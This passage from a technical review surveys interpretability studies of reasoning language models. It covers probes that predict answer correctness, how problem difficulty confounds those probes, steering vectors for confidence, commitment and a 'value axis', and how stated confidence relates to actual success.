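In ordinary written reasoning, whether a model can still reach the correct answer depends on how much more it may write, since it can always start again. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compares continuing a partial trace with starting afresh at the same total number of tokens. The closest comparison used 13 long traces by Ministral-3 3B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics. Continuing did better in all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly. But in 11 of the 13, a fresh start of up to 8,192 tokens also reached the threshold for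 counting the problem as solved. A good partial trace therefore mostly saved tokens and seldom led to an answer the model could not otherwise have found.

Most probing studies avoid this difficulty by predicting whether an answer is right, which only requires an answer key.

### Probes on intermediate answers

Reasoning models often reach an answer, doubt it and try again, so one trace can contain several answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe could distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones. They started a new segment of the trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" signalled a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted each segment's answer and compared it with the true one. The probe's input was the last-layer activation at the segment's final token. They allowed the probe to be a small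 neural network, but their search for the best size often selected a purely linear one.

The models were Alibaba's QwQ-32B and five versions of Llama and Qwen, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1. The questions came from GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH and AIME (competition problems), and KnowLogic (logic puzzles). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the best score, an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, though that test contained only 104 segments from 25 problems. The table gives the AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model when the training and test data differ.

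| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Transfer from mathematics to logic seems poor, but this may be because correctness is harder to read in the logic puzzles, rather than because it lies along a different direction. Even the probe trained on logic scored only 0.67 on the logic puzzles, and it did better on all three mathematics sets.

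The signal also appeared before the answer. On MATH, the probe's accuracy rose from 65% a tenth of the way through a segment to 69% halfway through, and peaked at 79% at the end.

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model early, accepting the first answer that the probe scored as at least 85% likely to be right. This cut token use by 24%, while accuracy on MATH fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers, which used a similar number of tokens, gave about 82.5% accuracy. So an outside program can make good use of the signal. The experiment did not test whether the model's own computation uses it, because stopping a trace changes nothing inside the model.

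Nwadike and colleagues raise two further objections. One is that the probe may partly detect whether the model has memorised the answer, because MATH was public before developers trained these models. Memorisation is less plausible for the AIME test, which used the exam held in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released the distilled models.

The other objection concerns unfinished traces. Zhang and colleagues capped each trace at 10,000 tokens in their early-stopping experiment, and Nwadike and colleagues found that 56.7% of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's traces on AIME 2025 were longer than that. But the early-stopping experiment used MATH, which is easier. For the AIME probes, Zhang and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens and discarded only longer traces, which left 29 of the 30 problems for the same model. The exclusions probably matter more for weak models on the logic puzzles,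 where 245 test questions remained for the smallest model and 320 for the Llama model.

### Success predicted after four tokens

In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) tested how early in a reasoning trace linear probes can predict whether the final answer will be right. He trained the probes on the beginnings of traces, mainly from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. The 1,500 problems came from MATH, half from its two easiest levels and half from its two hardest. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.84. A baseline that used text length and the model's uncertainty about the next token never exceeded 0.59.

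Four tokens are barely the start of a sentence, so the activation can contain little about how the attempt is going, but it can contain a great deal about the question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that linear probes predict success in mathematics and programming even before the model writes its first token, and that they detect a model-specific kind of difficulty that differs from human ratings. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) also predicted the difficulty of programming-contest problems from activations during generation, after removing the effect of trace length. The best R² for each reasoning model was between 0.22 and 0.37.

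David controlled for difficulty by scoring the easy and hard halves of the problems separately, which gave AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.72. This is only a partial control, because difficulty still varies within each half. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only the half each problem came from would already have an AUROC of 0.77 on the whole set.

The labels are harder to interpret because 566 of the 1,500 traces reached the 512-token cap before finishing. If unfinished traces count as failures, the probe is partly predicting whether the solution will be short.

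### Is the signal about the problem or the attempt?

Bulut shows why scores like these cannot separate a hard problem from a failing attempt. AUROC compares pairs, each made of one right and one wrong trace. If λ is the share of pairs in which both traces are attempts at the same problem, then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems).

A predictor that uses only the question gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5, even though its AUROC between problems can be very high. David collected one trace per problem, which makes λ zero, so the overall AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks problems.

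Bulut tested how well problem difficulty alone predicts the outcome of a reasoning trace. The predictor used only whether other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, not the trace itself. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. Across 192,315 public DeepSeek-R1 traces, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.873, comparable to the scores of published probes.

Bulut then closely reconstructed David's experiment on another model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, using a public collection with 256 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. With this many attempts, the same probe can also be tested among attempts at the same problem, and 22 problems had enough right and wrong attempts for this.

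| Tokens of reasoning | AUROC over all problems | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The reconstruction matched David's score after four tokens, but among attempts at the same problem, the probe did no better than guessing. The overall score also fell quickly as the model wrote more, which suggests that the early signal comes from the prompt and fades.

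The activations do contain a little information about the attempt itself. Probes trained after subtracting each problem's average activation reached an AUROC of 0.556 within problems at 32 tokens. Probes trained separately for each problem did well on three of the 22 problems, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered almost without reasoning.

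These results cover one model, one set of problems and the first 512 tokens. They don't refute Zhang and colleagues, who probe activations at an answer and use traces that contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Bulut predicts that a within-problem test would lower those probes' scores too.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect wrong answers from the last token of a complete reasoning trace. The headline AUROC was 0.95, for Qwen2.5-3B, and the four other models with held-out results had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85. They also generated five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The standardized difference (Cohen's d) was 0.55 to 0.69 in three models, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.69 if the scores are normally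 distributed, and 0.13 in a fourth, equivalent to about 0.54. In a model distilled from R1, the probe gave wrong attempts slightly lower error scores than right ones, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also used the probe to choose the best of 12 attempts at each problem. They count this as a failure to exploit the signal, but it is also a good test of what the probe detects, because knowing that a problem is hard doesn't help to choose among attempts at it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choice and 75% for the most common answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, they were right 70% of the time, slightly less than the 72% for random choice. Much of the probe's apparent ability to detect errors was probably an ability to recognise hard problems.

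Part of the signal comes from the reasoning the model has written, not just from the question. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K problems in numbered steps. Probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.63 on the first steps and 0.83 on the last, where the best layer reached 0.87. Balancing the traces for length lowered the score by only about 0.02. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the correctness of an answer correlates strongly with the activations at the end of a trace and weakly with those at the start. The content of the written reasoning explained most of the change.

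However, this late signal is quite specific to its setting. The score of Sun and colleagues' predictor fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on MATH-500 and to 0.64 on a general-knowledge exam. It fell to 0.60 on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer prescribed the format of the steps.

### Correctness directions in ChainSearch

With ordinary language models, nobody knows exactly what the model has memorised, a partial solution has no exact label, and testing a steering vector at every layer and token takes a lot of compute. ChainSearch avoids these problems by using a model with only 3 million parameters, four layers and 22 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). Nwadike and colleagues trained it from scratch, first on about 6.9 million random searches and then on about 808,000 searches by a modified version of A*, a standard search algorithm. They never put the same target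 in both the training and the test data, because similar puzzles with the same target can have the same solution.

About 96% of the trained model's operations were legal, and 71% of its final expressions equaled the target. Some of this difference may come from illegal operations accumulating over a trace, rather than from bad search. If each operation independently has a 96% chance of being legal, about a quarter of traces with eight operations contain an illegal one.

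Nwadike and colleagues gave each point in the trace two labels:

- Reachability: whether the current state can reach the target through further operations, without BACK. After a BACK, the label describes the restored state.
- Final-answer correctness: whether the expression at the end of the whole trace gives the target.

Reachability depends only on the puzzle, so a state counts as reachable if a solution exists, even if the model would never find it. Resampling labels instead depend on how often the model succeeds.

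They looked for directions at the numbers, operators, results and BACK tokens of 115,367 traces, and in every attention head and other component. They used probe weights, differences in means and direct optimisation. Direct optimisation freezes the model M and adjusts a vector v so that adding v to the activation makes a correct final expression as likely as possible. It minimises the sum of L(M(hᵢ + v), aᵢ) over the training traces, where hᵢ is the activation in trace i, aᵢ is a correct expression for its puzzle, and L is the average negative log-probability of the expression's tokens.

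The probe and the difference in means find a direction by comparing good cases with bad ones. Direct optimisation searches for a direction that produces the desired effect, so it can succeed even if no direction separates the good cases from the bad. Nwadike and colleagues applied direct optimisation only to final answers, because the model never outputs a statement about reachability that could be optimised.

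Both properties were linearly decodable. The AUROC for final-answer correctness was well above 0.5 early in the trace, dipped slightly, and then rose to about 0.94 by the end. The pattern was almost the same in traces with at most eight BACK tokens, so very long searches do not explain the rise.

A high score at the end of the trace is unsurprising, because by then the model has already written a state that either contains the target or doesn't. Bulut's objection could apply to the early part of the curve, because there appears to be only one trace per puzzle, and some puzzles are harder than others. The objection applies less to reachability, since that label can change several times within one trace.

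The methods did not all find the same direction. Vectors from attention heads were the most consistent across tokens, especially those computed from differences in means. Even there, the reachability and final-answer vectors typically had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. In the residual stream, the directly optimised vectors were hardly closer to the plane spanned by the other two than random vectors would be. The directions that distinguish correct traces are therefore largely different from those that make a correct expression more likely.

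### Steering the puzzle model

Nwadike and colleagues used validation puzzles to choose the settings for each steering experiment, then ran the model with and without steering on 256 or 512 test puzzles. Across all experiments, they tested 236 settings in 68,096 paired runs. Each row below covers 256 puzzles and shows the results of steering at attention heads, where the directions had looked most consistent. The rows include the best results displayed for attention heads.

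| Vector | Wrong answers made right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Direct optimisation, best result | 5 | 3 |
| Difference in means, best result | 5 | 4 |
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

At an error rate of 29%, about 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong without steering, and steering fixed at most five of them. Even the best row is consistent with no benefit, because a fair coin tossed eight times gives five or more heads 36% of the time.

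Other settings were no better. Reversing the vectors didn't reliably reverse their effect, and steering randomly chosen heads worked about as well as steering the heads with the clearest separation. Steering at more points in the trace changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The vectors did no better at the more local task of making the next state reachable.

The vectors changed the length of the traces, the use of BACK, and how often the final expression was well formed. But these changes differed between methods and positions and did not make the search better overall.

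The experiments rule out a strong and consistent effect from these vectors, but not a weak one. On 256 puzzles, a gain of one or two percentage points would be three to five answers, which is hard to distinguish from the random changes.

Direct optimisation was also limited because the preceding text during training was always the model's original trace. The vector could therefore learn to make a correct final expression more likely, but not to improve the search. If the original search had gone wrong, the vector would have had to produce the solution without the steps leading to it. This weakens Nwadike and colleagues' argument that a vector optimised for correctness should recover any benefit from changing behaviours such as backtracking. Vectors trained by reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, discussed later, address this limitation.

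### Results from larger models

A tiny model trained on only one kind of puzzle may not represent correctness as a general-purpose model does. A large model might, for instance, have a more general estimate of how well its approach is working, which is the idea behind the "value axis" discussed in the next section. Still, Yuan and colleagues found something similar in much larger models. Fully removing the probe's error direction from the activations during generation changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 53% to 55%, and that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 60% to 61%. An intervention eight times as strong lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 47% and raised the larger model's to 64%.

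They describe the error signal as diagnostic rather than causal. The steering results fit that description, but a more drastic test is weaker evidence for it. They mixed activations from a correct trace into a new attempt at the same problem, and at equal proportions the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65% to zero. This replaces half of the activation, including information about where the model is in its sentence, so it shows little about the error direction in particular. Subtracting only the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of just 15 problems, in which case the gain is two more correct answers.

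Sun and colleagues obtained the clearest positive result. They averaged the activations of correct traces at each numbered step to get an "ideal trajectory". As the model solved a new problem, they compared its activation at each step with the average for that step and moved it closer only if the difference exceeded a set tolerance, instead of adding the same vector everywhere. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and from 67.7% to 75.4% on seven-step problems, but hardly changed on shorter ones. At least 97% of previously correct answers stayed correct.

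These percentages are consistent with 13 more right answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. Those 18 answers would be about 1.4% of the 1,319 test questions, so the overall benefit is small, but it suggests that correctness signals can sometimes guide an intervention. The method may have helped by correcting unusual activations rather than by moving activations along a direction that represents correctness. The timing may also have mattered, since the method leaves ordinary steps unchanged.

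### A report of success need not contain the missing step

A vector can improve an answer only by changing what the model does next, and the right next step depends on the problem. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425, a good start is to multiply 10 by 50. With 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50 and the target 202, the model can multiply 8 by 25 and then add 2. A vector for "this is going well" can be present in successful traces for both puzzles without encoding either multiplication. Averaging over thousands of puzzles makes this more likely, because it largely cancels out the moves that differ between puzzles and keeps what the successful traces have in common.

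There is evidence that activations from a failed solution can contain the information needed to reach the right answer, in a form specific to each problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied single activations from a written solution into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately. Llama 3.1 8B had got roughly 200 of the GSM8K problems wrong when reasoning in writing. For all but six of these, at least one activation from the failed solution led the second run to the right answer. This criterion is lenient, because they tried every token at about half of the layers and counted a single success as enough. But when they replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked, so most of the successes depended on what the activations contained.

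Even information about the current step may go unused. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma-2-9B on a nested-bracket task that requires tracking how many brackets are open. A linear probe read that number from the activations with 82% accuracy, yet the model answered none of the problems correctly when it wrote out its reasoning. The required answer format might partly explain the score of zero. If so, the failure occurred between the stored count and the written answer, and making the count easier to read would not have fixed it.

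A general vector could still help indirectly, by making the model check more often or give up a poor approach sooner. That would improve answers to many problems, even though the vector doesn't contain the solution to any of them. But it would have to act at the right moment, since the puzzle model would lose a state from which it could have won if it went back from 450.

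## Confidence in the answer and in the current approach

To give up a poor approach at the right moment, a model needs to estimate how well the approach is working. It may stop checking too soon if it is overconfident, or abandon a good idea if it is underconfident. A direction for confidence could therefore control behaviour while carrying little information about correctness.

"Confidence" can refer to four different quantities. Suppose a model answers a history question correctly in six out of ten attempts, so the probability that its answer is right is about 60%. Its internal estimate of that probability, if it has one, might be 75%. When a user asks how sure it is, it might state 95%, but its answer might begin with "I think it was probably", which sounds less sure than any of these numbers. Researchers can measure the first quantity by resampling answers and the last two from the text.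 As a proxy for the internal estimate, they often use the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

### A guessing game with a hidden rule

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal estimate of whether a model's current strategy will succeed. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this quantity "value". To find it in Qwen3-8B, they needed text in which the prospects of success change at a known point, so they used a game:

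1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as containing a dash or naming a gemstone. The criteria came from a list of 50.
2. After each attempt the player receives +1 or −1, with up to five attempts per paragraph.
3. Somewhere between the second and the sixth paragraph, the player works out the criterion. From then on, every first attempt succeeds.
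4. Qwen3-8B reads the conversation. In the first paragraph after the discovery, Jiang and colleagues averaged its activations over the tokens that follow the one satisfying the criterion, and subtracted the average over the tokens before it.
5. They averaged these differences over all the conversations.

In the example, the criterion is a dash and the paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." The vector contrasts the words after the dash with the words before it.

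On 25 new criteria, position along this vector at layers 21 and 22 separated the tokens after the criterion was met from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95. The direction is therefore not specific to dashes or gemstones. This is weaker evidence that it represents value, because the tokens after the criterion is met also always come later in the paragraph, in both the old and new games. In addition, the player has worked out the criterion before starting the paragraph, so its prospects should be good from the first word. At the dash, the paragraph comes to meet the requirement, and the vector may be tracking that instead. The logit lens results are mixed. The tokens that the vector promotes include Chinese phrases for "bonus points" and "figure out a way", but the first on the list means "other issues". The case for calling the vector a value axis depends on what it does outside the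 game.

### The value axis in mathematics and code

Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B solve 455 AIME problems, then asked it, "Do you think your answer is correct?" and inserted either "yes" or "no" as the reply. The activation for "yes" lay further along the axis, but an axis for agreement in general would give the same result. They therefore also asked whether the answer was incorrect. This time "no" lay further along the axis, so the axis followed the meaning of the reply rather than the word itself.

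The signal was also present before the reply. Average position over the ten tokens before the reply predicted whether the model would usually say it was right, with an AUROC above 0.75. Because the label is the model's own opinion rather than the answer key, this result doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence is justified.

The axis also tracked confidence in the approach. Of 4,550 solutions to the AIME problems, 1,584 contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually". These solutions lay lower on the axis than other solutions of similar length, and their position dropped sharply just before the phrase appeared.

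Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with damaged versions. Correct code tended to lie higher on the axis. The separation was greatest for shuffled lines (Cohen's d of 1.05), followed by variables renamed to single letters (0.69), and was smaller for real bugs and syntax errors. Renaming variables doesn't change how a program works, so the axis responds at least in part to how well-made the code looks.

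Steering at layer 21 had the expected effects. Adding the vector made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out right, and subtracting it made this less likely. Reversing the question again reversed the effect, so the vector was not simply promoting the word "yes". Adding the vector also reduced backtracking, and subtracting it increased backtracking. In programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter code with fewer comments, and steering towards low value produced long comments containing the model's rambling thoughts. Steering at several later layers gave similar results.

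The model can show all of these signs of confidence without being right more often. In the published coding example, the task is to decide whether one string can become another by repeatedly sorting parts of it. Qwen3-8B wrote a heavily commented program when steered towards low value, a plainer one without steering, and one with no comments when steered towards high value. All three programs wrongly report that "ba" cannot become "ab", although a single sort does it.

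### Preference training raises the value of arbitrary words

Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 versions of the model, each to prefer one arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit". They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. After training, the models chose their word from a list 88% of the time, up from 27%.

The training also moved the words along the value axis, although its objective did not refer to the axis. The preferred word ranked highest on the axis among the options in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The rise occurred in 44 of the 50 models and also appeared in ordinary sentences containing the word. When a model had to use its preferred word in the names of functions and variables, it wrote fewer comments, as it did when steered towards high value. Models trained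 to avoid a word wrote more comments when they had to use it.

The axis cannot measure correctness alone, because calling a variable "keyboard" has no bearing on whether a program works. It seems to include whatever training has rewarded. Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a general expectation of doing well. One control supports this interpretation over the simpler idea that the axis marks things the model likes, by showing that the axis responds to what the model itself is doing. Training hardly changed how often the preferred word ranked highest when it appeared in the user's message (19.3% before, 20.2% after), but raised the rate from 24.1% to 35.9% when the word appeared in the model's own reply.

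Ordinary prompts fit this interpretation too. Among some 57,000 user prompts, the highest on the axis were requests for precise tasks, such as extracting a number from a passage into a fixed format. The lowest included "is Taiwan China?" The model did not show this pattern before post-training. Training on GSM8K moved correct answers to new GSM8K questions higher on the axis, but did not do so for MATH-500 questions. However, most of the evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and other reasonable definitions of value might yield a different vector.

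### Confidence and commitment in larger models

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they have already found. *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) measured this in three 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen3 and a Qwen model distilled from R1. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. The average reasoning trace proposed an answer about eight times. About 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, and in those the models proposed it between 4.7 and 8.6 times on average.

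Cheng and colleagues computed two difference-in-means vectors to find out what makes a model stop. For the confidence vector, they interrupted the trace after each proposal with the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They calculated the expected digit from the probabilities of all ten digits, then contrasted high-confidence proposals with low-confidence ones. The commitment vector contrasts final proposals with earlier ones.

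They then added and subtracted each vector at 500 proposals and measured how this changed the stated confidence and the probability that the next token would be a backtracking word such as "Wait". The table shows the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting.

| Model | Vector | Probability of backtracking | Stated confidence (0 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | confidence | 0.585 | 4.72 |
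| Olmo 3 | commitment | 0.556 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3 | confidence | 0.645 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3 | commitment | 0.641 | 1.22 |
| Distilled Qwen | confidence | 0.744 | 6.09 |
| Distilled Qwen | commitment | 0.814 | 0.56 |

The confidence vector controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment vector, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment vector hardly changed stated confidence. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the most effective layers. Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on behaviour if later layers respond to both.

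The logit lens suggests why the transfer works in only one direction. In Olmo, the confidence vector promotes words like "flawless" when added and "questionable" when subtracted. The commitment vector promotes the marker that ends the reasoning when added, and words like "However" and "But" when subtracted. The commitment vector may therefore act mostly on the choice of the next word, while the confidence vector changes something that influences both the next word and the stated number. This explanation fits the results in Olmo, where the confidence vector worked best at layer 23 and the commitment vector at layer 43, but in the distilled model both worked best at layer 46.

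Two controls address simpler explanations. Stated confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence vector might only distinguish late proposals from early ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore built another version from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. They also built a vector directly from cases with high and low probabilities of backtracking. This vector was the most effective at changing backtracking, but it too had little effect on stated confidence.

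### Shorter traces with little loss of accuracy

The effect lasted beyond the next token. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence vector after a mid-trace proposal, the rest of the trace was 1,323 tokens shorter on average and contained about four fewer proposals. Subtracting the vector made the rest of the trace 2,511 tokens longer. Accuracy changed little, as one would expect if most of the omitted text only rechecks an answer that never changes.

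Steering weakly from the first token was riskier. It shortened traces by 8% to 20%, but Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, a loss of about six correct traces out of 120. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering brought accuracy back to 79.2%. The delay did not help the distilled model on the same problems. Its accuracy was 63.3% without steering, 60.8% with immediate steering and 58.3% with delayed steering. Differences of three or four traces may be chance.

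Steering with the vector at full strength cut the probability of backtracking at the next token by about half or more in all three models, while replacing a proposal with a sentence that expressed certainty barely changed it. Adding a confident sentence after the original proposal worked better. It made the models end their reasoning soon afterwards more often than steering did, perhaps because two proposals in a row resemble the end of a normal trace.

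Steering shows what adding the vector does, but not how much the models rely on this direction without steering. Position along the direction correlated with commitment in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), but not at all in the distilled model. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with commitment (0.15 across all proposals). Models also sometimes stop without being confident, remarking that they have spent long enough on the problem.

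### Where a model computes the confidence it states

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks, or it might do so while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, with trivia questions answered without a chain of thought. The prompt contained the question and answer, then a line break, then the request for a confidence rating. A token's activation cannot depend on later tokens, so at the line break the model has no information that the request is coming.

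Steering at the line break still changed the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the rating was most effective at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. When Kumaran and colleagues copied the line break's activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, the high rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Copying between two questions with similar ratings caused no such shift.

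The researchers then blocked individual attention links between tokens. With a short prompt, blocking the link from the line break to the final colon changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% for a control link. Blocking the links from the question and answer to the colon changed no more ratings than the control did. This is good evidence that the model stores a confidence signal just after the answer and retrieves it later. The effect is modest, so the model probably uses other routes too.

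The stored signal contained more than the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%. Probes could also decode confidence at positions where steering had no effect, including the token right after the line break.

### Whether confidence drives behaviour

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether the confidence signal affects a model's decision to answer, and not only its self-report. OpenAI's GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The probability it had assigned to its original answer predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty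 or wording.

To test causation, they steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence vector. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest setting towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest setting towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, because it was answering questions it would otherwise have declined.

The vector clearly controls abstention, but its construction makes this less surprising. It was built from high-confidence cases, where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and low-confidence cases, where the two were close. It therefore already contains the difference between answering and abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of its effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real options. But the model picks whichever option is most probable, so that shift is almost the decision itself,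 and the percentage is little evidence of a separate confidence stage.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a design that better separates stated confidence from answer probability. It extracts a vector for each from Gemma 4 31B just after the model has answered, isolates the part specific to each, and adds these parts to the model's activations during a later decision to commit or abstain.

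Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence and answer probability were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models tested, each measure improved predictions of abstention when added to the other, even though stated confidence predicted correctness less well than answer probability did. In Gemma, a probe on the activation just before the answer predicted both measures reasonably well, but its AUROC for correctness was only 0.59.

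### Stated confidence and actual success

If a model's confidence can differ from its success in behaviour, the model may also represent the two along different directions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested this in versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the model's success rate on each question over 50 attempts, and trained a linear probe to predict it from the activation at the end of the question. In Qwen2.5 7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate. The model has not yet written anything at that point, so the probe can only measure how hard the question is for the model.

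A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence when the model was asked to rate itself without solving the problem. The weights of the two probes had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Comparing only single vectors might miss a wider overlap, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each property. The angles between these sets were about as large as those between random sets. Removing the ten success directions from the activations left at least 96% of the second probe's ability to predict stated confidence.

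However, the answer depends on how one defines a direction. When Miao and Ungar used differences in means instead of probe weights, the directions for confidence and success had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving the problem disrupts the model's judgement. But their prompt asks for the rating first, and they describe taking activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning has taken place. If so, the change must come from the instruction to solve the problem.

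Steering changed the model's stated confidence over a wide range. For Llama on MATH, the average was 45% without steering, 18% at the most negative strength, and 86% at the most positive. However, the vector came from prompts that told the model how confident to be, for instance that it was "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, so it may partly represent following such an instruction.

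Miao and Ungar then combined the two directions. For each question, they used the first probe to estimate the success rate, then chose the steering strength that should make the model state that number. The average gap between stated confidence and success fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to express it. But an outside program used the probe's estimate to set the steering, and that program could have reported the estimate directly.

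### Stated confidence during reasoning

In these experiments, models state their confidence before or after answering, or when interrupted. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four models solve mathematics problems and write after every step how sure they were of that step and of the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution without seeing the confidence ratings. It chose the same step as a human in 28 of the 30 solutions checked.

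At the first mistake, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of mistakes in Llama 3.1 8B, and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. Later steps are more likely to follow a mistake, so the step number alone distinguished steps before the first mistake from the mistake itself and later steps with an AUROC of about 0.7. Among steps with the same number, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561, close to chance.

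This seems to contradict the finding that the value axis drops before a model backtracks, but several differences could explain it. Theron used ordinary chat models without the long training in reasoning that encourages self-correction. He also used the printed number, which was nearly always close to 100 and so could carry little information. Cheng and colleagues used the probabilities of all ten digits, which can vary even when the most likely digit stays the same. Finally, the drop before the word "Wait" occurs when the model is about to reconsider, whereas most of the errors in Theron's study went unnoticed. The value axis might not move at all at such errors, and Theron's results can't rule this out because he did not examine activations.

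The models did respond to doubt that came from outside. Theron cut solutions off at the first mistake, inserted a confidence of either 10% or 95%, and let the model continue. Llama reached the right answer in 20.8% of continuations with the low number and 10.6% with the high one. For Phi-4, a 14.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, the figures were 24.5% and 2.0%. Inserting doubt after a sound step, however, made right answers less common. Llama succeeded from such steps 68.8% of the time with the low number and 81.8% with the high one.

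These figures show how accurate an error detector would have to be for inserting doubt at the steps it flags to help. If a share p of the flagged steps are mistakes, inserting doubt at them changes Llama's success rate by 10.2p − 13.0(1 − p) percentage points, which is positive only if p is above 56%. For Phi-4 the threshold is about 45%.

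## Deliberation: backtracking, continuing and deciding

Inserting doubt into a reasoning trace can help only if the model hasn't yet settled on an answer. Once it has, it is no longer deliberating, but it can still appear to be, because it can go on lengthening the trace, writing "Wait" and working through checks of earlier steps.

*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) dates the change by interrupting the reasoning trace of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and scoring every answer option at the start, at each quarter and at the end. The model counts as committed from the first checkpoint where its eventual answer ranks first and stays first at all later ones. In 33.8% of its multiple-choice errors, it had committed to the wrong option by the midpoint. The test is retrospective, so it doesn't rule out that a different continuation from the same checkpoint would have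 changed the ranking.

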